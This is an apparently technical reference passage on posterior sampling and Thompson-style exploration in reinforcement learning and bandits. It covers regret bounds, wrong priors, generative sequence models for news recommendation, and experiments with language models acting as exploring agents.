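In a variant of the chain, the actions' effects were roughly reversed in two of the five states. An agent whose prior assumed the same slip probability in every state did worse than on the original chain, because its prior excluded the true model. An agent whose prior allowed for an unknown number of groups of similar states did better than one that learned each state separately.

### Whether extra draws are worth their cost

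On this variant, BOSS did significantly better with ten draws than with one. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy found no such advantage on their chains, where a version of PSRL that combined several draws did about as well as ordinary PSRL but required more computation. They suspect that some earlier comparisons favored multiple draws because the single-draw agent made a new draw at every step.

That explanation does not fit BOSS, which follows the same schedule for any k. A more likely reason is that BOSS rarely redraws. Once every action in every state has reached its threshold, the agent never draws again, so one pessimistic draw can permanently keep it from a good action. PSRL makes a new draw each episode and can recover from a pessimistic draw in the next one. As long as its posterior changes little, ten episodes with one draw each are as likely to include an optimistic draw as one episode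 with ten draws. The extra draws mainly save episodes, which matters most when there are few episodes.

Computation time grows with k because drawing k MDPs takes k times as long as drawing one, and planning in an MDP with k·A actions also takes longer. In the 2009 simulations, one draw from the prior with unknown groups took about ten seconds for a maze with 36 squares, although separate processors could make the draws in parallel.

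### Many draws for a worst-case guarantee

*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) uses extra draws to bound regret in each environment separately, not just on average over the prior. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of earning the best possible long-run average reward at every step. The setting has no episodes and requires only that the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

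The algorithm makes a new plan whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. For each state and action, it draws a number of transition vectors of order S·log(S·A/f), where f is the permitted probability of failure. It then merges them as BOSS does. With probability at least 1 − f, and for H of at least order S⁴·A³, its regret is at most of order

D·S·√(A·H)·log²(S·A·H/f).

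Agrawal and Jia prove that a single sampled transition vector is optimistic enough with a probability of only about 1/S, so it takes roughly S draws to expect one success. The logarithmic factor in the number of draws makes it unlikely that any state-action pair is left without one. The draws also come from a distribution much wider than the posterior, because the algorithm adds a constant to each count and then divides by 120·log(H/f).

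This procedure applies only to actions that the agent has tried often enough. For the others, the algorithm slightly reduces its estimates of the transition probabilities and assigns the remaining probability to one randomly chosen next state. With ten states, four actions, a million steps and f = 0.0005, the published constants set the threshold at about 1.9 billion tries, so the agent would never draw from the widened posterior. Agrawal and Jia did not try to optimize their constants, and think that a different proof might remove the need for a separate rule for less-tried actions.

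The best known lower bound for this setting is of order √(D·S·A·H). An earlier version of the work, *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017), gave an upper bound of order D·√(S·A·H) for large H, which would match the lower bound's dependence on S. The journal version's bound is larger by a factor of √S and has the same order as the original UCRL2 bound.

The difference comes from the step that bounds how much an error in the transition probabilities can change the expected value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to 100 states equally often, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If the states' values were fixed in advance, the standard deviation of the error would be at most 1.6% of their range. But the agent computes the values from its draws, so they can be high for the same states whose probabilities a draw overestimates. In the worst case, the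 error is about 13% of the range. The journal version always includes a factor of √S to cover this worst case, but the 2017 version omits it once the agent has tried an action often enough.

Osband and Van Roy's proof that PSRL's Bayesian regret is of order L·√(S·A·H) for Dirichlet priors also extends a result for values fixed in advance to the worst case without adding such a factor. Their √S improvement over the 2013 bound may therefore need the same correction, even though the simulations on chains agree with it.

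Extra draws provide a guarantee that does not depend on a correct prior, but Agrawal and Jia say it is unclear whether they are necessary for the algorithm or only for the proof. The main practical advantage over UCRL2 is that the agent can use any standard MDP solver instead of searching over a continuous range of transition probabilities.

### A wrong prior over environments with states

Simchowitz and colleagues extend their H² theorem to partially observed environments, where the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state, such as a noisy reading of its position. In an MDP, the signal is the state itself. Let P and Q again be the right and wrong priors, ε apart. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for an n-Monte Carlo rule, one whose action probabilities change by at most n times the distance between posteriors,

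|expected total reward with prior P − expected total reward with prior Q| ≤ 2nBH²ε.

The printed definition of the n-Monte Carlo property for this setting omits the factor n, as does the printed bound of 2Hε on the probability that the two agents' runs diverge. The proof includes the factor and obtains 2nHε, which the reward bound requires.

B is stricter here than in a bandit, where it limits only the gap between arms within the same environment. All expected rewards, in all states and environments, must lie in one interval of width B, because agents whose runs have separated can be in different states. The number of states and the form of the transitions do not appear in the bound, but an ε of 0.01 is harder to achieve than in a bandit because the prior covers S·A transition distributions. If the prior for each of RiverSwim's 12 combinations of state and action is off by 0.001, independently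 of the others, the total distance can be almost 0.012.

The theorem covers rules that make k new draws at every step, which are k-Monte Carlo. It does not directly cover PSRL, because PSRL's later actions in an episode depend on an earlier draw. Suppose two agents have posteriors 0.01 apart. Each has a 1% chance of drawing an MDP in which the best plan starts by opening a certain door, but one agent's plan then goes left and the other's goes right. If opening the door reveals nothing, the posteriors stay 0.01 apart, but given that both agents have opened it, their next actions are certain to differ. The same is true if the 1% is replaced by any smaller probability, so no fixed n makes PSRL n-Monte Carlo in every such case.

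The theorem does apply if we treat each episode's policy as a single action, the episode's states and rewards as the observation, and its total reward as the reward. (This derivation is this reference's own.) The agent then makes K decisions instead of K·L. PSRL chooses each policy from one draw, so n = 1, and the range of rewards per decision is L·B. The bound becomes

2·K²·(L·B)·ε = 2K²LBε.

An agent that makes one new draw at every step has n = 1 and H = K·L, so its bound is 2K²L²Bε, which is L times as large. When the draw is kept for the whole episode, the two agents have only one chance per episode to choose differently, instead of L. The table compares three rules for ten episodes of 20 steps with B = 1, where no agent can lose more than 200.

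| Rule | Bound on the loss for ε = 0.01 | Bound is informative for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| One new draw at every step | 800 | 0.0025 |
| One draw per episode (PSRL) | 40 | 0.05 |
| Five draws per episode, merged | 200 | 0.01 |

With ε = 0.01, merging five draws therefore leaves no guarantee. These limits apply to the worst case, and a merged policy may well earn more than PSRL with either prior.

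For long runs, comparing the agent with the best policy again gives a better bound. This bound is PSRL's Bayesian regret under Q plus ε·H·B. In the example, ε·H·B is only 2, but the bound on the regret is far above 200, so the total is useful only for runs of millions of steps.

As in bandits, these results require a correct likelihood, which an agent lacks if it treats a noisy position reading as its true position.

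### Optimism from a reweighted posterior

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, obtain optimism by changing the distribution instead of increasing the number of draws. Their algorithm, MOPS, gives each model a weight proportional to

prior probability · exp(fit to past data + γ · sum of the values it predicted for past episodes).

The fit combines the log-likelihood of the observed transitions with the squared error of the predicted rewards. The predicted value is what the model's best policy would earn in that model, scaled between 0 and 1. The parameter γ sets the strength of the optimism. If two models fit equally well after 100 episodes but predict values of 0.9 and 0.5, then with γ = 0.1 the first has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the second.

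A model's high predicted value is an advantage only while the model also predicts the data well. If the agent acts on such a model, its policy either earns a high reward or leads to rarely visited states, where new data can show that the model is wrong.

The analysis starts from an identity like the one for PSRL. The regret of a policy equals the model's one-step prediction errors, summed over the states the policy visits, minus the amount by which the model overestimates the best achievable value. Optimism increases the subtracted amount, so the task is to keep the prediction errors small. Agarwal and Zhang bound them using the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions and the true distributions of next states and rewards. This distance also bounds the total variation distance, and therefore the effect of transition errors on the predicted value.

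The decoupling coefficient measures how well a model's accuracy on the data already collected carries over to the states a new policy will visit. When the coefficient is small, accuracy carries over well, and the agent needs relatively few episodes to find a nearly optimal policy. The coefficient can be small even when the number of states is infinite, for example if the transition probabilities are linear in a few known features. But the theory assumes that the set of models contains the true one, which the seller's set in the pricing example does not.

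### Sampling values instead of environments

An agent can also avoid modeling transitions. Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect for the rest of the episode if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. *Q-Learning with Posterior Sampling* (ICLR 2026) adds exploration by keeping a normal distribution for each Q-value and drawing from it, much as Thompson sampling draws mean rewards. This takes less computation than PSRL because the agent never solves a sampled MDP.

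The paper proves a regret bound of order L²·√(S·A·H), up to logarithmic factors, when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The known lower bound for this setting is of order L·√(S·A·H), so the two differ by a factor of L, the number of steps per episode. The guarantee applies to each environment separately and does not require a correct prior over MDPs.

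## A news recommender that samples from a learned sequence model

A news site that publishes ten new articles in the morning has their headlines but no clicks. A Bayesian agent would need a prior that turns each headline into beliefs about a click rate, and such a prior is hard to write down for text. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, replace the prior and likelihood with a sequence model, which predicts each observation from those before it. Here its input is a headline and the clicks so far, and its output is the probability that the next reader clicks. (K is again the number of arms, here articles, and S is again an entropy. Numbers in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

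The method treats uncertainty as missing data. If the site could see how each of the day's H readers would respond to every article, it would know the best article and have nothing left to learn. Imagine these responses as a table with one row per article and one column per reader. Showing an article to a reader reveals one entry. For each new reader, the agent

1. copies the responses it has seen into the table,
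2. generates the missing entries of each row one after another, adding each generated response to the sequence before predicting the next,
3. averages each row, counting real and generated clicks alike, and
4. shows the article with the highest average and discards the generated entries.

The agent does not retrain the model during the day. New clicks only lengthen the sequence from which the model predicts.

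### Why a completed row is a posterior draw

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes, each given the earlier ones. So if the model's next-outcome probabilities are right, the generated entries have the same joint distribution, given the data, as the real missing entries. The average of a completed row is then a draw from the posterior of that article's average, and the probability that the agent shows an article equals the posterior probability that the article is the best. This is Thompson sampling, although no click rate appears as an unknown parameter.

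Under a flat Beta(1,1) prior, after s clicks from N readers, the next reader clicks with probability (s+1)/(N+2). Suppose the day has three readers and no one has seen the article yet. The first generated reader clicks with probability 1/2. After one click the second clicks with probability 2/3, and after two clicks the third clicks with probability 3/4, so three clicks have probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/4. Totals of zero, one and two clicks also have probability 1/4 each, just as they would if the agent drew a click rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and then simulated three readers at that rate.

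If the agent instead generated all three readers' outcomes independently, each with click probability 1/2, three clicks would have a probability of only 1/8. The difference grows with the length of the row. For 500 readers, feeding each outcome back into the model gives averages spread evenly from 0 to 1, while independent draws nearly always give averages between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Two coins with the same next toss

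An agent can predict the next outcome accurately without knowing how much it could learn from observing it. Suppose coin A is fair, while coin B always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. A perfect model gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss of either coin. But an agent that tosses coin B once learns how it will land every time, while tossing coin A gives it no information about later tosses.

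Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. A long generated sequence for coin A has an average near 0.5. For coin B, the first generated toss determines all the others, so the average is 0 or 1. The agent therefore picks coin B with probability 1/2 until it has tossed B once, and after that it always picks the better coin.

Suppose the agent generates only the next toss of each coin, picks the coin with the higher result and breaks ties at random. After coin B has landed heads once, the agent always generates heads for it. It also generates heads for coin A half the time, and breaking those ties at random leads it to pick coin A in a quarter of its decisions. If coin B landed tails, the agent picks coin B in a quarter of its decisions. In both cases it keeps losing 0.125 per decision on average, even though its model predicts perfectly.

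The clinic would have the same problem. Even if it knew that the cure rates were exactly 0.6 and 0.9, comparing one simulated patient per treatment would lead it to give 35% of patients the worse treatment. Russo and colleagues warned against this mistake.

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, proved that one-step sampling can have linear Bayesian regret even when one of the two arms always gives zero reward. For normal rewards, the variance of the next reward is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the mean plus the noise in a single reward. More data reduces only the uncertainty about the mean. Averaging the rewards in a long generated sequence removes the noise and leaves that uncertainty, which is what Thompson sampling needs.

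In simulations by Mittal and colleagues with two normal arms and 100 decisions, full generation had up to 60% less regret than one-step sampling. They also use the two coins, and state that full generation leads the agent to toss coin B first. Thompson sampling tosses coin B first only half the time. A rule that values information, such as the look-ahead rule 2-RHC with enough weight on the next choice, would always toss it first.

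### Regret and prediction loss

Cai and colleagues measure the model's accuracy by its log loss on past articles. For one article, this is

ℓ(model) = expected sum, over the H readers, of −log(probability the model gave to the reader's actual response),

where each prediction uses the headline and the earlier responses. The true distribution has the lowest possible loss. A learned model's excess loss, ℓ(learned) − ℓ(true), equals the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions of a complete row.

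The learned model also defines a simulated world in which it generates the readers' responses. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any decision rule, Cai and colleagues prove that

regret per decision with real readers ≤ regret per decision in the simulated world + √(½·K·(ℓ(learned) − ℓ(true))).

The regret here is an average over tasks, and it compares the agent with the single article that has the most clicks over the day. For Thompson sampling with generated outcomes, the theorem becomes

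regret per decision ≤ √(K·log K / (2H)) + √(½·K·(ℓ(learned) − ℓ(true))).

With ten articles and 500 readers, the first term is 0.15.

The proof compares the two worlds before the agent has acted:

1. Fill in the whole table in advance, so that the jth showing of an article reveals the jth entry of its row. The table, the headlines and the agent's own random choices then determine its regret.
2. Replace the true distribution of the table with the learned one. As in the earlier comparison with the best arm, average regret per decision changes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by the square root of half the KL divergence. The rows are independent, so the KL divergence is K times the excess loss of one row.
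3. In the simulated world the agent's model is correct, so the usual bound for Thompson sampling applies.

Errors do not multiply as the agent acts on them, because the whole table already contains every response the agent could ever see.

Cai and colleagues also bound the error in the draws. For any rule used to collect the data, the average KL divergence from the true posterior of the table to the distribution of generated tables is at most K times the excess loss. (The proposition states the two distributions in the opposite order, but the proof establishes the order given here.) Phan and colleagues showed, with constructed examples of approximate posteriors, that a small divergence of this kind does not rule out linear regret.

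### What the penalty requires

The penalty is small only if the model predicts well on articles like those the agent will face. The theorem assumes that the training articles and the new ones come from the same distribution, that articles are independent, and that the true responses don't depend on the order of readers. The learned model's predictions may depend on that order. If a site trains the model on articles from an ordinary year and then covers an election, the model's loss on past articles no longer determines the penalty.

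The loss also counts every reader's response to every article, whereas a site's records contain only the responses of readers to whom an earlier recommender showed the article. Cai and colleagues suggest filling these gaps by resampling the observed clicks, but they leave open how well the method works on records that an earlier selection rule has distorted. With complete data, a site could estimate ℓ(learned) on articles it kept out of training, but it still would not know ℓ(true). It could therefore tell which of two models has the smaller penalty, but not how large that penalty is.

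For a fixed excess loss per article, the penalty grows in proportion to √K, so going from 10 articles to 100 multiplies it by 3.2. The penalty can also grow with the length of the run, because the excess loss adds up over H predictions. An average excess of 0.001 per prediction adds up to 0.5 over 500 readers, which makes the penalty for ten articles 1.6, even though regret per decision cannot exceed 1. To keep the penalty at 0.05, the excess over all 500 predictions must be at most 0.0005, or one millionth per prediction. This requirement is less strict when the errors come only from a wrong prior, because their sum never exceeds the KL divergence between the priors, however many predictions are made.

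Cai and colleagues give an example in which the loss never fades. A safe arm succeeds half the time, and a risky arm has a success rate of 3/4 or 1/4, each equally likely, but the learned model gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/H². With one arm of each kind and H = 500 decisions, the agent tries the risky arm in at most one run in 500 and loses about 0.125 per decision on average. However, the model in this example gets worse as H grows. If each arm is equally likely to be safe or risky, the excess loss per arm is about 2.8 for H = 500, which gives a penalty of 1.7 for two arms, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

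Good headlines reduce the other term of the bound. Suppose the model is right, and the headlines leave on average only M articles with more than a 1/H chance of being the best. Cai and colleagues prove that the regret per decision is then at most

(K − M)/H + √(M·log K / (2H)).

For 100 articles, 1,000 readers and M = 5, this is 0.20, compared with 0.48 from the general bound.

### Readers with known features

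*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* extends the method to use the information a site often has about each reader. The agent generates the features of future readers along with the missing clicks. It then fits a policy, which is a rule that picks an article based on a reader's features, to the completed table and applies it to the current reader. The designer chooses how to fit the policy and can include limits such as a budget or a fairness requirement.

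Regret compares the agent with the policy that the same fitting method would produce from the real complete table. Theorem 1 of the paper states that

regret per decision ≤ √(K·S / (2H)) + √(2·(ℓ(learned) − ℓ(true))),

where S is the entropy of that policy's choices for the H readers, given the headlines and the readers' features. K is missing from the penalty because ℓ now adds up the losses of all the articles. If each article has an excess loss of x, the penalty is √(2·K·x), twice the penalty without contexts.

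With two articles, S grows only like log H times the VC dimension of the policy set, which measures how flexible the set is. Allowing more complicated policies therefore weakens the guarantee, but it gives the agent a better policy to aim for. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the distribution of readers' features and that past clicks do not affect who visits next.

### Calibration and regret in experiments

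In a 2024 paper, since revised, Cai and colleagues first ran experiments on synthetic arms whose true prior they knew. They trained a small neural network on 2,500 arms, then gave the agent ten new arms at a time and averaged the results over 500 runs. The agent's regret was nearly as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior, and lower than that of Thompson sampling with flat priors.

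For the news task, Cai and colleagues trained on 9,122 articles from a Microsoft dataset and kept another 2,280 for testing. DistilBERT, a small language model, processed the headlines. The task was only partly real, because they shifted the articles' click rates to center on 50%, without changing their order, and gave the agent simulated clicks at these rates.

To test calibration, Cai and colleagues generated 250 completed rows for each synthetic test arm and used the spread of the rows' averages to form an interval for the arm's success rate. They did the same for the news articles before any reader had clicked. The intervals for the articles contained the true rate as often as intended, with no later adjustment, and were slightly narrower when the model used headlines instead of news categories. Intervals from an ensemble of 50 neural networks contained the true rate far less often than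 intended. The researchers suspect that the ensemble measured uncertainty about the average article with a given kind of headline and missed the variation between individual articles.

Across 500 runs with ten articles each, the agents that used headlines had the lowest regret. They did only modestly better than Thompson sampling with flat priors and no headlines, so accurate uncertainty estimates did not produce a large gain on this task.

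The agent generated 500 responses per article instead of completing the whole row. Even this took 5,000 predictions for each reader. Completing the row gave similar regret, while generating far fewer responses increased it. If an article's click rate is 0.5, the average of 500 responses has a standard deviation of 0.02 from the readers' randomness alone. With ten responses the standard deviation is 0.16, and with one response the method becomes one-step sampling.

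One-step sampling failed in the synthetic task even though it used the same trained network. Generating a single reward per arm led to linear regret, because the agent never stopped choosing at random. Averaging 500 independent predictions of the next reward removed the noise but also the uncertainty about the arm, so the agent became nearly greedy and did poorly in long runs.

Cai and colleagues also compared their method, which predicts rewards, with a sequence model trained to predict the best action. The two did about equally well after training on 2,500 arms, but with only 25 training arms, predicting rewards worked much better. They suggest that a record of the best action contains less information than the rewards because it does not show how much better one arm is than another.

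The tests with reader features used ten articles, 500 readers and 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that full generation had lower regret than three rules that used the same sequence model to predict only the next reward. It also beat two standard linear methods that had not learned from earlier tasks.

### Language models as samplers and explorers

The regret theorem applies to any sequence model, including a general language model that receives the headline and past clicks in its prompt. But such a model may predict poorly on the site's articles, and its predictions may not be consistent with one another as Bayesian predictions are. Under Bayes' rule, the current prediction must equal the average of the predictions the agent might make after the next outcome, weighted by their probabilities. With a flat prior, for example, the probability of a click starts at 1/2 and is equally likely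 to move to 2/3 after a click or 1/3 after no click.

In three experiments in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that language models violated this condition and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian uncertainty should. If an agent generates long rows with such a model, the rows' averages can drift away from the current prediction without any new evidence. Mittal and colleagues show that a network built to ignore the order of past outcomes can still violate the condition. In their tests, such a network did about 10% worse than an ordinary transformer on sequences longer than those used in training.

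A language model can also carry out the steps of posterior sampling in words. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this for PSRL, the method that draws one environment per episode. The agent keeps a text describing what it knows and how uncertain it is. In each episode, one call to the language model uses this text to write a plausible environment, and further calls choose actions that would be best there. After the episode, another call revises the text. The text replaces the posterior, but nothing guarantees that the written environments occur with the right probabilities.

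The first test gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 decisions among five arms, one with a success rate of 0.6 and four with 0.4. Regret depended strongly on the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. Even at a temperature of 1, the draws in many runs favored the arm with the most successes so far. Arumugam and Griffiths expect this to cause linear regret in longer runs.

At a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret (20 runs) than exact Thompson sampling (1,000 runs). This is weak evidence that the draws were accurate, because exploring less than Thompson sampling often lowers regret in a short run. The correct spread of the draws also shrinks as data accumulate, so a temperature that works early in a run may not work later.

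The other tests revealed two further kinds of failure:

- **A prior without the truth.** In a customer-service task with 20 turns, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. The list sometimes omitted the true cause. When Arumugam and Griffiths added the correct solution and let GPT-4o choose its probability, the agent did far better than other language agents. A real help desk could not make this correction, because it would not know the answer.
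- **Errors in bookkeeping and planning.** On a version of RiverSwim with only three states, GPT-4o could not keep track of the rewards and transitions it had seen, and its regret was linear. With o1-mini, a newer OpenAI model, regret was about as low as with exact PSRL. On a longer river, planning errors returned.

The method worked best in problems without random transitions. It had lower regret than competing language agents on a lock with 720 possible codes and on the word game Wordle. In Wordle, the best competitor was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when the competitor used the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the same design as a general template. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes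 related methods, including one that substitutes temperature for posterior uncertainty, and warns that exploration through language can become unstable when rewards are noisy or there are many arms.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated how players choose what to observe from what they conclude from it. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and is then scored only on whether they name the biased one. The optimal player is right in 67.8% of games, and the 46 people who completed the test were right in about 61%. The best language models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people.

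Extended reasoning mainly improved the models' final answers. Across eight models, it reduced the loss in success rate from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poorly chosen button presses by only 3.0. Every language model lost more through its choice of presses than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one case. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

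The optimal strategy in this game is to always press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one, without randomizing. The models' losses therefore came from failing to use the evidence when choosing what to observe, which a better method of drawing random samples would not fix. The models named in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-mini on RiverSwim shows how much such results can depend on the model.
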